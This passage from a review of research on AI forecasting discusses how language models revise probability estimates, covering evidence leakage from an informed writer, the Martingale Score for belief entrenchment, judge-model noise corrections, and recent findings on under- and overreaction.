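### Evidence written with hindsight

In an earlier version of the experiment, Jenkins and Cardei had the evidence for each level written by a language model that had access to the outcome and instructions not to reveal it. They then repeated the experiment with a writer that did not have access to the outcome.

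Without any evidence, the models gave the true outcome a probability of about 52% in both versions. At the top of the ladder, they gave it 68.7% when the writer knew the outcome and 56.6% when it did not. The average slope, measured as a share of each model's room to improve, was about four times as large when the writer knew the outcome.

| Model | Slope, writer knew the outcome | Slope, writer did not know |
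|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.080 | 0.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.079 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5 | 0.069 | 0.025 |
| GPT-4o | 0.066 | 0.010 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.058 | 0.025 |
| o3 | 0.053 | 0.016 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.049 | 0.003 |

An audit searched the informed writer's ladders for telltale phrases and late dates and found explicit leakage in only 1.67% of cases, but this check did not reveal the problem. A writer can favour the right answer without stating it, by choosing which true facts to include. If six reports pointed to a ceasefire and six pointed against one, a writer who knows that the ceasefire happened may summarise four of the reports that pointed to it and one that pointed against it.

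Jenkins and Cardei's second possible explanation is that the writer who did not know the outcome produced weaker evidence, especially when the decisive facts emerged just before the question resolved. They cannot separate the two explanations. In either case, the size of a model's revisions depends on who wrote the evidence, so slopes from different studies are not comparable. Instead of having evidence written for the test, a tester can use articles published before each forecast date, as Ye and colleagues did.

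### How much depends on the questions

Jenkins and Cardei also found that differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in final Brier scores, and differences between models for only 0.5%. Every model gets a bad score when a surprising event happens, and nearly every model gets a good score when an expected one does.

This makes it risky to compare models that answered different questions. Suppose the estimated shares are right, which leaves about 14% for everything else. To make the chance error in a comparison half as large as a typical real difference between two models, a tester needs about 115 questions if both models answer the same ones, or about 800 per model if each answers its own random set. The study's 40 questions are too few in either case.

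The shares are uncertain because there were only seven models, and the shares vary with the type of question. In the version with the informed writer, the question's share was 87% on Manifold, 77% on questions from ForecastBench, and 61% on questions about counts of armed-conflict events. The model's share was 0.8%, 3.2% and 7.5%, respectively. The model's share also depends on which models the researchers chose, so a small share does not mean that all models are equally good.

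Rankings based on slope were unreliable too. With the uninformed writer, the seven models' ranking by slope was not significantly correlated with their ranking by final Brier score. With the informed writer, one adjusted measure matched the Brier score ranking fairly well (rank correlation 0.71), but it was the best of five measures tried on seven models, and Jenkins and Cardei call the result exploratory.

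### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, proposed a test that needs neither a crowd nor an outcome. It fits the regression

revision = α + M × (first belief) + error,

where the first belief is a probability, and M is the Martingale Score. If beliefs form a martingale, M is zero. Foster and Stine also regressed revisions on earlier forecasts.

A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall. He et al. call this belief entrenchment, a tendency to revise in favour of one's existing view regardless of the evidence.

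The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and on whether a conference should accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. Each was also tested with no added instructions, with a request to think critically, and with an order to argue only for its existing view.

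M was positive in 51 of the 54 settings with chain-of-thought reasoning. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. At 0.037, one step moves beliefs of 80% and 20% about two points further apart. If every step had the same effect around a midpoint of 50%, ten steps would move them to about 93% and 7%.

Debate gave a different result on the forecasting questions, where M was negative in 12 of 18 settings and never significantly different from zero. The three negative scores with chain-of-thought reasoning all came from paper decisions under the instruction to argue only for the existing view, even though that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment. In forecasting, the same instruction raised the score for five of the six models, as expected.

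Settings with larger Martingale Scores, whether positive or negative, tended to have worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions. On He and colleagues' fitted line for chain-of-thought reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponds to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponds to a Brier score above 0.25. The relationship remained after they adjusted for the model, the instructions and other differences. They acknowledge that they did not establish the same link for paper decisions, where the acceptance decision is a noisy standard.

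### Entrenchment or a cautious start

A positive Martingale Score shows an error, but the error may be in the first belief rather than the revision. Suppose a model first gives some events a 65% chance and others a 35% chance, then reasons and moves to 80% and 20%. The high beliefs rise by 15 points and the low ones fall by 15, so the score is 0.30/0.30, or 1. Whether the reasoning helped depends on how often the events happen.

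| How often the events happen | Martingale Score | Brier score of first belief | Brier score of last belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 1 | 0.183 | 0.160 |
| 65% and 35% | 1 | 0.228 | 0.250 |

In the first row, the model started too close to 50% and reasoning corrected the mistake. In the second row, the model's initial beliefs were right and reasoning made it overconfident, which is what He and colleagues mean by entrenchment. Both rows have the same score because the calculation doesn't use the outcomes.

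Language models plausibly start with cautious forecasts. All five runs of Murphy's agent on the "Gulf of America" question began at exactly 50%, which meant only that the agent had no information yet. Identical first forecasts can't be scored, because the regression requires first forecasts that differ. If they differ slightly but stay near 50%, almost any useful research will produce a large positive score.

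He and colleagues report that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. This gives only limited support to the benign reading, because they measured closeness by absolute distance, which can fall while the Brier score gets worse. In the second row of the table, for example, the distance falls from 0.455 to 0.41 but the Brier score worsens. The link between high Martingale Scores and poor Brier scores is better evidence, and it supports entrenchment. If the positive Martingale Scores came mainly from cautious first beliefs that reasoning corrected, there would be no obvious reason for the settings with the highest scores to be less accurate. The most direct check would compare the calibration of the first and last beliefs on the forecasting questions.

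The opposite problem arises when the first belief is too extreme, as when a forecaster opens at 90% and 10% instead of 80% and 20%. Correcting that mistake gives a negative score, which looks like overreaction to new evidence.

### Noise and the judge model

Random error in the first belief also makes the score negative, just as it does in Nordhaus's regression. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that a perfectly rational forecaster whose beliefs have variance V, measured with independent errors of variance σ², will get a score of

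−σ² / (V + σ²).

If beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points and errors have one of 5 points, this is −0.038, about the same size as the average score in forecasting but with the opposite sign. With errors of this size, an observed score of 0.037 would correspond to a true score of about 0.08. Independent noise therefore cannot explain He and colleagues' positive scores, and may have made them too small.

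He et al., however, took the probabilities from another model, GPT-4o, rather than asking the models for their own. They gave GPT-4o the question and the list of reasoning steps and asked it, as an independent observer, to estimate the probability before any reasoning and after each step. A one-sided argument may therefore change GPT-4o's estimate even if the model that wrote it would state the same probability throughout.

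The judge received all the steps at once, which could make the scores too high. Suppose that beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, that a reasoning step typically changes the belief by 10 points, and that the judge's number before the step already includes a fifth of that change. M will then be about 0.025 even if the reasoning is perfectly rational, because the earlier number partly reflects the coming revision. Nobody has measured whether later steps affect GPT-4o's earlier numbers in this way. A tester could find out by showing the judge one step at a time.

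He and colleagues checked the judge against other judges. Its numbers correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators, on about 20 problems each, and at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models. This agreement shows that different readers interpret the arguments similarly, but not that the numbers match the beliefs of the model under test. The other judges also had the same opportunity to look ahead.

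Akke and colleagues propose a correction for independent errors. They predict the next revision from the previous belief rather than the current one. The error in the previous belief appears in neither the current belief nor the next one, so it cannot create a false relationship between belief and revision. In a simulation of a rational agent with noisy measurements, the usual score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002. The correction fails if errors persist from one step to the next, as they might when a judge misreads an argument.

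They also correct the excess-movement test. Noise tends to make consecutive revisions reverse each other, so they estimate the noise from the size of these reversals and subtract its contribution. In the simulation, this reduced the apparent excess from 0.024 per step to about zero. But the method treats every reversal as noise, even when a forecaster really overshoots and then corrects, so it will underestimate that kind of overreaction.

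### Newer models

The models that He and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had only their own reasoning to work with, not new evidence. DeepSeek R1, which its developers trained specifically to reason, showed the least entrenchment. Agents with search tools can abandon a first forecast. Chai and colleagues describe a session in which one version of their agent gave a 4% chance that the word "leprechaun" would occur in an episode of a television series, because the word is rare. It then raised the forecast to 94% and 95%, and the event happened. A rational forecaster who says 4% should later reach 94% in at most about one case in 23, so this was either a rare exception or a poor first forecast.

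Newer models usually revise in the right direction when the evidence is clear. Jhang gave models an everyday scene and a hypothesis about it, then a sentence that made the hypothesis more or less likely. The typical shift was calculated as half the difference between the forecast after a strengthening sentence and the forecast after a weakening one, so the first forecast cancels out. Across 15 setups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average shift was between 16 and 29 points in the right direction. When the sentence began "Someone said that", the shift was significantly smaller in 13 of the 15 setups, by 2 to 9 points, as one would expect for hearsay.

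Jhang does not claim that these revisions were the right size, because the data contain only the correct direction. The size also depended on how the question was asked. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at 0% or 100% by 7 to 39 percentage points. This helps a tester, because a model that starts at 100% cannot raise its forecast in response to good news. In most setups, however, it also made the revisions smaller, by up to 14 points.

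When Bayes' rule gives an exact answer, a tester can check whether a model revised its forecast by the right amount. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models followed the rule more consistently, but every model revised too little. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models without a reasoning stage still broke the rule, whereas models that reasoned first gave nearly exact answers in problems with a simple formula, even after ten pieces of evidence. Current models that reason first can therefore do the arithmetic of revision. The harder part of real forecasting is judging how strong each piece of news is, and these problems give the model that information.

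When models have to judge the strength of the evidence themselves, recent studies mostly find that they overreact. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), the model Qwen3-32B saw 40 past values of a number series and forecast the next ones, revising as each new value arrived. It overreacted to the latest value in all six types of series. The overreaction was strongest where changes soon fade and weakest in a random walk, where the latest value is the best forecast. People showed the same pattern of errors in the original experiment.

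Akke and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on laboratory searches, in which a model chooses batches of experiments over ten rounds to find, for example, the best combination of ingredients for a chemical reaction. A judge model used each model's reasoning to estimate how likely that model thought each ingredient was to be in the best combination. With the corrections for noise, all five models showed excess movement and negative Martingale Scores, the opposite of entrenchment. The result was the same when the researchers inferred beliefs from the models' choices of experiments, and when they hid the chemical names so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge.

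The models' estimated beliefs changed about three times as much after the first batch of results as in later rounds. The models may have overreacted to a few data points, or they may have rightly given up first guesses that were too confident. Akke and colleagues report that the estimated beliefs were clearly overconfident, but they cannot tell whether the models or the judge caused this.

This study applies the excess-movement test to recent language models that were searching for a good recipe. Nobody appears to have published the same test for AI systems that forecast real events. The laboratory result can't replace that test, because the models chose which evidence to collect and received precise measurements, while a forecaster of elections or strikes must weigh news reports that other people chose to write.
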